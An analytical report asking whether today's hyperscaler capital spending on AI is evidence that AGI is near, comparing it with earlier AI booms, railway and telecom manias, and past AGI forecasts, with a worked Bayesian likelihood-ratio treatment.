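# Does heavy investment in AI show that AGI is near? Today's money and political backing compared with earlier AI booms

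## The argument from investment, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that present methods will lead to it. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, about three-quarters of it in AI. Governments have added funds and political support, and customers pay for the current models. Some analysts conclude that people would not commit such sums unless something big were close. Others answer that earlier AI booms with ample funding and official backing ended badly.

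Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and the chips inside them. A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta, that runs very large cloud data centers. In this report, near-term AGI means AGI by the end of 2030.

A hype cycle is a rise in expectations and funding for a technology, followed by disappointment and cuts. The consultancy Gartner's version adds a recovery. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists its stages as an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity.

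An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest after a boom. The term was already circulating in 1984, when the Yale professor Drew McDermott told a conference panel that some people used it for a worst case in which companies and governments abandoned the field. It refers to the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Historians disagree about whether there have been one or two AI winters, so there are few past busts to reason from. Senator counts one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and another from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column for Communications of the ACM, argues that the 1970s winter never happened and that the later one lasted two decades.

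### The Market Weight Signal

The clearest published version of the argument comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the usual ways of predicting when AGI will arrive: expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. They then add an indirect indicator they call the "Market Weight Signal".

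Sarma and colleagues argue that the size of the investment separates current AI development from earlier hype cycles. When the RAND team gathered its figures, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. On their reasoning, companies invest in the hope of a return, and a return on this spending requires AI with transformative capabilities, so the spending amounts to an implicit forecast that such AI is coming. Unlike survey respondents, the companies lose their own money if they are wrong. Previous AI booms never came near this scale. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade.

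The argument is weakest where it infers expectations of transformative AI from spending. To support this step, the RAND team cites OpenAI's mission statement, which names AGI, and Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Neither company is among the four whose $300 billion the argument relies on. A hyperscaler might invest only because it expects strong demand for cloud services.

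Sarma and colleagues attach three caveats of their own, and they are serious ones.

- **The biggest spenders often make the boldest claims.** Their forecasts and budgets can then prop each other up. An executive who has promised AGI soon has to fund the attempt, and the funding then looks like proof that the promise was sound. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) contains a blunter version, in which shifting AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure.
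- **Rivalry can drive spending without conviction.** A company that gives near-term AGI a 10% chance may build as fast as one that gives it 60%, if it thinks that coming second would be catastrophic. There is also a milder form that needs no view on AGI whatever. Hyperscaler capex is "partly defensive", according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), because a company that stops investing may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers.
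- **The spenders have few other uses for the capital.** A small number of hyperscalers hold a great deal of money and see few comparably attractive investments. The total then partly measures how rich they are.

In a summary table, the RAND team rates capital investment "High" as a signal, level with trends in computing power. A note under the table explains that the ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts dates. "High" still seems generous on independence, given the caveat about forecasts and budgets reinforcing each other. The table also says that investment shows industry belief in near-term *progress*, which falls well short of belief in near-term AGI.

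Large language models drafted most of the document's text, first GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5. Human researchers supplied the outlines, checked facts and citations, and directed the revisions. They take responsibility for the result and saw no pattern suggesting that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction. Still, the document synthesizes existing literature and reports no new research, and the models that drafted it come from companies with an interest in the answer. The Market Weight Signal is best read as a tidy statement of a view many people already held.

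### The case from convergence, and a reply from history

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, had made a related case to EU policymakers a year earlier. Its *Beyond the AI Hype* (2025) argues that technical progress is accelerating, "traditionally conservative companies" keep investing, and experts have brought their forecast dates much closer, which together suggest transformative effects within years rather than decades. A shorter FAQ version adds that leading AI providers already earn substantial revenue and face more demand than they can serve. It also cites large American, Chinese and European funding plans as signs of "serious commitment".

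CFG adds to the RAND version by considering who is spending. Money from a cautious company should count as stronger evidence than money from a reckless one. But CFG names Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and Meta had recently spent heavily on the metaverse, which the FAQ itself mentions among technologies that fell short of their promise. The three developments are also not independent, because companies invest when the models improve, and experts revise their predicted dates after watching the same models. CFG concedes that some firms may be investing because others are. Its target is also looser than AGI. It uses "transformative" to cover radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, which a technology could bring about without doing most human work.

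The 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, is a reason for caution about this argument. Companies and governments invested heavily in them. Haigh describes how fear of Japanese competition led governments in the United States and Europe to fund the field, while entrepreneurs founded new companies at a remarkable rate. The technology also had commercial value. The computer maker DEC claimed that an expert system for configuring customers' orders, together with a related system, saved it more than $40 million a year. An AI winter still followed. The episode shows that a boom of this general kind can happen when AGI is decades away, but not that the present boom will end the same way. Senator, who draws lessons from the same episode, allows that a boom can also subside gradually or turn out to be justified, and he does not rule out reaching AGI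 by scaling up current techniques.

### How far the forecasts differ

How much the investment should change someone's view of whether AGI is near depends on what they already believed, and informed people disagree widely. The forecasts below were current by early 2026. Sarma and colleagues collected all of them except Demis Hassabis's, which comes from *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*.

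| Forecaster | When | What the forecast covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, survey median | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labor | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | Early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria, an easier bar than many definitions | About 2033 |
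| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | June 2025 | "AGI", undefined | Will begin to happen in 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | 2025 | "AGI", undefined | About a decade away |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Models at Nobel laureate level across several fields | One to two years |

Definitions account for part of the spread. The two similar-sounding questions, asked in the same survey, produced medians 69 years apart. But definitions do not account for all of it, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

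The forecast dates have also moved. The survey median for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, and the Metaculus median was around 2070 in 2020. Some forecasters have recently moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, shifted his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

A median of 2033 implies less than a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and the survey median of 2047 suggests an even lower one. A starting probability of 20% is therefore reasonable for illustration, though a reader who trusts Amodei will find it far too low.

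### What makes one boom stronger evidence than another

That starting figure is the prior: the probability a person gives a claim before counting the evidence in question. How far the evidence should then move them depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule for combining the two uses odds:

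*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

A 20% prior that AGI is near is odds of 1 to 4. If today's investment is three times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

The same result is easier to see by counting 100 possible futures, with AGI arriving by 2030 in 20 of them. If an investment boom occurs in 60% of those 20, which is 12, and in 20% of the other 80, which is 16, then 28 futures have a boom. AGI arrives by 2030 in 12 of those 28, or 43%.

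This calculation doesn't use the amount invested. If a boom is equally likely whether AGI is near or far away, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%, however many billions are invested. Size matters only to the extent that a very large boom is harder to start without real progress to support it.

Saying that today's investment is stronger evidence than past hype therefore means saying that it has a higher likelihood ratio. A bigger boom can have a lower ratio. In an invented example, the 1980s boom had a 30% chance of occurring if AGI was near and a 20% chance if it was not, so its ratio is 1.5. Today's much larger boom had a 90% chance if AGI is near and a 75% chance if it is not, because the companies are rich and afraid of one another. Its ratio is only 1.2, which makes it weaker evidence than the 1980s boom. If the 75% were 30% instead, the ratio would be 3, and today's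 boom would be much stronger evidence.

Most of the disagreement is over how likely spending like this would be if AGI were not coming by 2030. The RAND caveats about rivalry and scarce alternatives are reasons to estimate that probability higher, while "skin in the game" and the caution of conservative companies are reasons to estimate it lower. Past booms help a little, since they show that such spending can happen without AGI. The other half of the ratio is how likely the spending would be if AGI were coming by 2030. No boom has yet ended in AGI, so any estimate of that probability rests on judgment.

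Near-term AGI may well require heavy spending, but a boom could still be weak evidence that AGI is near if booms are also common when it is not. The absence of a boom would be stronger evidence that AGI is not near. Suppose the chance of a boom is 95% if AGI is near and 70% if it is not. Seeing a boom would then raise a 20% prior that AGI is near to about 25%, whereas seeing no boom would lower it to about 4%.

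### Four routes from money to a date

The argument so far treats the money as a sign of what the spenders believe. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, the venture investor David Cahn (2025) asked readers to imagine a "market-implied" probability of AGI, inferred from total data center capex, and a "science-implied" one, which scientists would reason out from first principles. He thought the two were diverging, partly because progress in new models had tapered off. Later evidence counts against that premise. Sarma and colleagues report that, in a December 2025 test, the length of task Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half the time was nearly five hours, above the existing trend. Cahn's distinction is still useful, because capex gives a forecaster new information only if the spenders, or the investors behind them, know something that the scientists' published reasoning leaves out.

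Money can also help cause AGI by paying for chips, electricity and researchers, whether or not funders' beliefs about AGI are sound. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* separates this role from money's role as evidence by asking about a crash. A crash would leave developers with less money to train new models, which could delay AGI even if it had been within reach. It might also be evidence that AGI was never close, and a person could accept either point without the other.

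State backing should be considered separately from private investment, because governments do not spend for profit. An official may support AI because they have seen confidential evidence of what it can do, or may only fear a rival country, as officials in the 1980s feared Japan.

Customers pay for what a system does for them now, so revenue is most directly evidence of present usefulness. Concluding from this that AGI is near requires a further argument.

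Each of these routes has its own likelihood ratio, but a forecaster cannot simply multiply the four together, because that could count one underlying fact, that the models have improved, four times. Revenue encourages investors, their money buys the computing power that improves the next model, and the better model brings in more revenue and attracts ministers' attention.

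## How today's AI spending compares in size with earlier booms

RAND's figure of $300 billion a year is well out of date. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of the four companies RAND named and Oracle, a software company that now builds data centers for AI customers. The figures up to 2025 come from company filings, and those for 2026 are mostly the companies' own forecasts.

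| Capex, $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | **155** | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | **150** | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | **226** | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | **381** | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | **755** | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | **1,090** | 3.4% |

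(The 2023 share is the $150 billion total divided by GDP of about $27.7 trillion.)

Spending was flat until 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The forecast for 2026 implies a further rise of 98%. By the end of 2025, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US economic growth.

The 2027 figures are much less certain than the others. No firm has issued formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each figure from contracts, leases and stated plans. Their Amazon estimate, for instance, is based partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips.

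Company results from late October 2026 raise this year's total further. Fitzgerald (2026), whose *Follow the CAPEX* keeps a running tally of cloud companies' spending, puts the combined third-quarter capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The four now expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Oracle's $65 billion brings the total to about $800 billion, or 2.5% of US GDP.

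Amazon accounts for much of the increase. It now plans to spend about $220 billion this year, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably together spend more than a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend as much as $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

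### What the totals include and leave out

These totals also include spending unrelated to AI, on warehouses, delivery networks, offices and ordinary cloud computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending, so about a third went to other parts of the business.

There are two rough ways to estimate how much of this spending goes into AI. The first treats the 2022 total as the normal level and subtracts it from the 2026 forecast, which leaves $600 billion, or 1.9% of GDP. However, the 2022 total already included some AI spending, and ordinary cloud services would have grown since then anyway. The second applies the previous section's estimate that about three-quarters of the largest cloud companies' investment goes into AI, which gives about $570 billion, or 1.8%. The two results are close enough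 to suggest that AI makes up most of the total.

The totals also leave out some companies' spending. Wachter and Wachter note that Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller data center owners spent another $38 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which is expanding the Colossus data centers in Tennessee, plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

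Leases keep more spending out of the capex figures. Meta is paying for only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion in future purchases, on top of $152 billion in leases that have not yet begun and other obligations. These sums are spread over many years, and little of the money has yet appeared as capex.

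The GDP shares are the firms' worldwide spending divided by US GDP alone, so they overstate how much of US output goes into AI. They are still good enough for comparisons in which the differences are large.

### Earlier AI budgets

Every earlier AI effort was tiny compared with these totals. Except for the Cyc figure, the sums below are the round numbers that histories of the field usually repeat, and some could be wrong by a factor of two. The conversion to 2026 dollars uses US consumer prices.

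| Effort | Money at the time | Per year, in 2026 dollars | Per year, as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project MAC at MIT, funded by the Pentagon's research agency, 1960s | About $3 million a year | $30 million | 0.0004% |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982–1992 | About $400 million in all | $120 million | 0.002% (of Japan's GDP) |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion in all | $280 million | 0.002% |
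| Companies' spending on AI worldwide, 1985 | About $1 billion a year | $3 billion | 0.02% (of US GDP) |
| Cyc, 1984–2002 | About $60 million in all | $8 million | 0.00005% |
| Five firms' capex, 2026 forecast | $755 billion a year | $755 billion | 2.4% |

The Project MAC row omits 1960s Pentagon funding for AI work at Stanford and Carnegie. It also includes spending on things other than AI, since much of Project MAC's money went into letting many users share one computer. Neither correction would change the overall comparison.

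The fairest match for today's boom is the row for companies' spending in 1985, at the height of enthusiasm for expert systems, because it covers an industry rather than a single program. The AI part of the five firms' 2026 capex, about $600 billion, is some 200 times larger in constant dollars and a little under 100 times larger relative to the US economy. These ratios understate the increase, because much of the 1985 money paid for companies' in-house AI departments, including staff, whereas capex leaves out most salaries.

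### RAND's comparison with Cyc

Sarma and colleagues reached a bigger multiple, "over two orders of magnitude", by comparing one year of today's spending ($300 billion) with Cyc's whole decade of funding ($500 million), which gives a ratio of 600. Cyc's funding averaged $50 million a year, so the ratio of annual spending is 6,000.

The $500 million figure is probably wrong as well. RAND took it from Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, where Haigh writes that the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies, gave Cyc's leader, Doug Lenat, over $500 million and a staff of 400 researchers. Those numbers fit the whole consortium much better than they fit Cyc, which was one of its projects. MCC employed about 400 people and had a total budget of about $55 million a year, or $550 million over a decade.

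Other evidence suggests that Cyc was a far smaller effort. The Associated Press article *Trying a Different Approach to A.I* (2002) describes it as a $60 million project after 18 years of work. The abstract of *CYC*, Lenat's own 1995 account, puts the work since 1984 at a "person-century", or 100 years of one person's labor. Four hundred researchers working for a decade would have put in 4,000 person-years. Later estimates put the total over four decades at only about $200 million.

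Correcting the error makes RAND's ratio larger. If Cyc cost $60 million over 18 years, it cost about $3.3 million a year, and $300 billion is 90,000 times that. A comparison that can yield 600, 6,000 or 90,000 is not a useful measure. The underlying problem is that it compares the budget of one research project with the construction spending of four of the world's largest companies. Dividing Amazon's capex today by the budget of a single university laboratory could give a similarly large ratio.

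RAND's broader point about scale survives all this, because the industry-wide comparison is enough to support it.

### Railways and fiber-optic cable

The closer precedents in size come from outside AI. In the mid-1840s British investors rushed to buy railway shares, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new line. By the usual estimates, railway construction peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income. That is nearly three times the share of US GDP that the five technology firms are spending in 2026 and twice the share that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027.

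During the railway boom of the 1840s, Britain's network grew from about 2,000 miles of line in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, although companies never built roughly a third of the mileage Parliament had approved. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their 1845 value. Many shareholders had paid only a deposit on each share, and the companies demanded the rest in installments while prices were falling.

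Investors can be right that a technology will be widely used and still lose most of their money. The number of railway passengers roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, while railway shares were collapsing. Companies had built competing lines at high cost, and there was too little traffic to give all of them the returns that investors had expected.

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s was smaller, peaking at about 1.5% of US GDP according to Wachter and Wachter. The five firms' capex was just below that level in 2025 and is far above it this year.

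American telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable across the country and under the oceans, partly because of a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. It was actually doubling about once a year. By 2002 only a few percent of the long-distance fiber carried any traffic. Two of the biggest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt that year, WorldCom after an accounting fraud. Their shareholders lost everything they had invested, and their lenders lost heavily. Demand caught up over the following decade as broadband and online video spread, and companies that had bought the idle cable cheaply profited.

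Fiber lasts for decades, so the cable was still usable when demand finally arrived. Much of what technology firms are buying now has a shorter life. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The remaining 35% went on data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. If demand for AI arrived as late as demand for fiber did, most of today's chips would be worn out or obsolete before customers needed them, though the buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

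Timing matters more to today's investors than it did to the railway companies, because a hyperscaler buying chips in 2026 needs them to earn back their cost by about 2032. Ordinary AI services could bring in that money if enough customers bought them, so the short deadline doesn't necessarily mean that investors are betting on near-term AGI.

### From cash to debt

The railway and telecom companies depended on outside money, but until recently the hyperscalers paid for data centers with profits from advertising, software, online retail and existing cloud services. They also had cash to spare. RAND describes this situation in its third caveat, that the spenders have few other attractive uses for their capital.

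According to Fitzgerald, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (the cash left from their operations after capex) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

In the latest quarter, three of the four companies, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, had negative free cash flow. Their combined shortfall was $45.2 billion, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Finance.ua. Meta's shortfall was $2.1 billion, its first since it went public in 2012. Amazon's position has worsened most, with its free cash flow over twelve months going from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, Chittum reports. Besides capex, Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall reflected a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking up on chips it plans to sell. Microsoft had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

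Accounting rules explain how these companies remain very profitable despite their negative cash flow. When a company buys a server for cash, the full price reduces its free cash flow at once, but its reported profit falls by only part of that price in each year of the server's life. A fast-growing building program therefore drains cash long before it hurts profit. Profits will come under pressure later, when the company is deducting part of the cost of several years' worth of servers at the same time.

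Large technology companies are borrowing to help fund their AI spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion in investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, which also reports that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion in 2027. The bonds equal roughly 40% of the five firms' capex over the same nine months, though some of the money may have replaced older debt. Alphabet has also planned to sell $85 billion in securities, and Meta plans to issue $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

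Debt makes the present boom more like the telecom boom, when companies borrowed in expectation of traffic that had not yet appeared. The two still differ greatly, because Global Crossing had little to fall back on when its network failed to make money. The hyperscalers could repay a good deal of debt from their older businesses even if AI earned less than they expected, although Oracle is much smaller than the other four and less able to absorb losses.

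Borrowing also changes what the spending shows about the companies' beliefs. A firm with idle cash may build data centers because it has no better use for the money. That explanation is less plausible for a firm that has run out of idle cash and is borrowing to build more, because it could stop building instead. RAND's third caveat is therefore weaker in late 2026 than when RAND made it. The caveat about rivalry is as strong as before, since a company afraid of losing to a competitor will borrow for that reason too. The bond buyers add little evidence, because a lender who expects Alphabet's advertising profits to cover the interest does not need an opinion on AGI.

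### How far size can move a forecast

Spending grew from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP in three years, which is too fast to be the routine expansion of cloud computing. The firms either expect demand for AI to grow far beyond its present level or fear lacking capacity if it does. The earlier AI winters are also a poor guide to how this boom will end, because none of the earlier AI efforts reached even 0.1% of GDP.

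It is much harder to infer from the size of the spending that AGI is near. Relative to the economy of its time, the railway mania was nearly three times as large as today's AI boom. Railway investors were paying for faster transport, and telecom companies for more bandwidth. Both booms show that investors will commit several percent of GDP, or something close to it, to a technology that is useful but nothing like AGI. They are reasons to think a boom like today's would be fairly likely even if AGI were not coming by 2030, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Two cases are too few to give a precise figure, and a forecaster could reasonably object that no railway promoter was trying to automate human work.

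Amazon's stated reasons for its spending don't depend on AGI. The company told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in the quarterly remarks of either Amazon or Alphabet. A company might well spend $220 billion in 2026 whether it believed AGI was four years away or expected only a cloud market several times its present size.

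## What earlier AI booms promised and what followed

Railway and telecom investors misjudged their profits, but the railways and cables worked. In earlier AI booms, the technology fell short or arrived years later than its builders had predicted. The three earlier booms were in "thinking machines" from 1956 to about 1974, expert systems in the 1980s, and self-driving cars from about 2015. None of them led to AGI. But leading researchers predicted general machine intelligence only in the first, so the common complaint that experts keep promising AGI and missing the date is based mostly on that period.

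### Thinking machines, 1956 to 1974

Early AI researchers had a few striking programs, including one by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that proved theorems in formal logic. In November 1957 Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The address was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In the passage that *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces, Simon based his predictions on the existing programs and the speed of research.

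Two of the four predictions came true about 30 years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Neither program was useful outside its specialty. Simon (1998) pointed out that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote this in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email to a professor who had asked about the predictions.

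Other forecasts from the period did concern general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original text of many of them for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Date it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, mathematician | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972–1989 |
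| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | A machine that designs better machines and transforms science | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984–2004 |

Muehlhauser thinks later writers exaggerate the hype of these years. In the most extreme quotation, from a 1970 *Life* article, Minsky predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also wrote that a Stanford robot called Shakey could explore the moon for months by itself, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald.

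Muehlhauser's other example is less convincing. He doubts that Simon's 1960 forecast meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage. But people could have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were capable of all of them, just as a lawyer who types quickly may still hire a typist. In an earlier Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), Haigh quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years". That is very close to a forecast of AGI by 1985.

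Not all researchers shared Simon and Minsky's optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Some early optimism had probably faded by then, but there had been prominent doubters from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

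In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, showed reporters his perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that learned from examples. It learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence.

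Most other AI programs of the time searched through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, a program must check a thousand sequences to look three steps ahead and a billion to look nine steps ahead. Programs that solved toy problems therefore ran out of time on real ones. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that the simplest perceptrons could not learn certain elementary distinctions, such as "one or the other but not both". Networks with more layers could, but nobody yet knew a good way to train them.

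Funders lost patience with one part of the field at a time. The US government had supported machine translation since a 1954 demonstration that used 49 hand-picked Russian sentences and a 250-word vocabulary. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of scientists, reported that no machine could yet translate general scientific text and that none would soon. The government had spent about $20 million by then, and it cancelled further funding. The British government ended support for AI at nearly every university for reasons given in a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill.

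The cuts were partly political. According to Haigh, Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress worried about the armed forces' influence over universities and restricted the Pentagon's research agency to projects with a military purpose. Haigh disputes that there was an AI winter in the 1970s, partly because membership of the main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. But joining an interest group takes little commitment, so membership could have grown even while the large laboratories were losing their grants.

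### Expert systems in the 1980s

After these disappointments, many researchers stopped looking for general methods of reasoning and tried to capture what specialists knew. An expert system had a set of if-then rules and a separate program, the inference engine, that applied them to a case. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system got a case wrong, they traced the rules that had led to the mistake and asked the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led much of this work, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

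The best-known system, XCON, turned customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers into complete specifications for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a second system were together worth $40 million a year to it, though the textbook Muehlhauser quotes credits the full amount to XCON. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column. Even at $150,000 each in pay and overheads, they would have cost about $9 million a year, so the systems were probably still worth having.

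Few other companies had a problem as large and regular as DEC's. The chemical company DuPont had about 100 systems in use and saved an estimated $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system, which would not pay for many knowledge engineers. The systems could not learn, and they gave unreliable answers in cases just outside their rules. Senator adds that they often automated only a small part of a job, so that doctors, for example, gained little from diagnostic programs because diagnosis takes up little of their time. Many suppliers sold "shells", which were inference engines without rules, though writing the rules was the main cost.

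The market for Lisp machines collapsed because of competition from cheaper computers, which would have hurt it even if expert systems had worked perfectly. Lisp machines were expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, so they could improve their machines faster and charge less. By 1987 customers could run Lisp well enough on these machines, and most Lisp machine manufacturers soon failed.

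The sellers mostly did not promise general intelligence. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated trends in computer power and had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 *Fortune* article he found opened with talk of genuine machine intelligence, but the rest described how hard researchers were finding even simple, narrow tasks. The main exception was Cyc, whose leader hoped that with enough everyday knowledge it would learn the rest by reading.

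People who were there also disagree about how big the industry became. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, it grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, someone who dealt with AI vendors at the time writes that the expert systems business never grew very large and got more attention than it deserved.

### Self-driving cars from about 2015

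The Pentagon's research agency gave up on a self-driving land vehicle in 1987. The idea returned with far more funding after Google's test cars passed a million self-driven miles in 2015. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on its Cruise subsidiary, and the whole industry is commonly estimated to have spent about $100 billion by 2022. Much of that came from large companies that risked their own money and employed the leading engineers.

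| Company | Stated in | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Human drivers still gave nearly all rides in 2021 |
| General Motors | 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in large cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in 2022, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |
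| Waymo, Google's sister company | 2018 | Enough cars within a few years for a million trips a day | About 57,000 trips a day in early 2026 |
| Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

A million miles was much weaker evidence than it seemed. American drivers travel roughly 100 million miles for every road death, so a test fleet could cover a million miles without encountering most of the situations that kill people. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged an injured woman along the road.

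In 2022 the effort to build driverless taxis looked like a failure, but Waymo kept going with money from Google's parent company and outside investors. In early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. The companies that gave up had been right that driverless taxis were possible but wrong about how long they would take.

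### How well people have predicted AI

An old joke holds that AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Thirty-four of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The dates in 15 of the 95 had already passed, and these failed predictions showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same biases.

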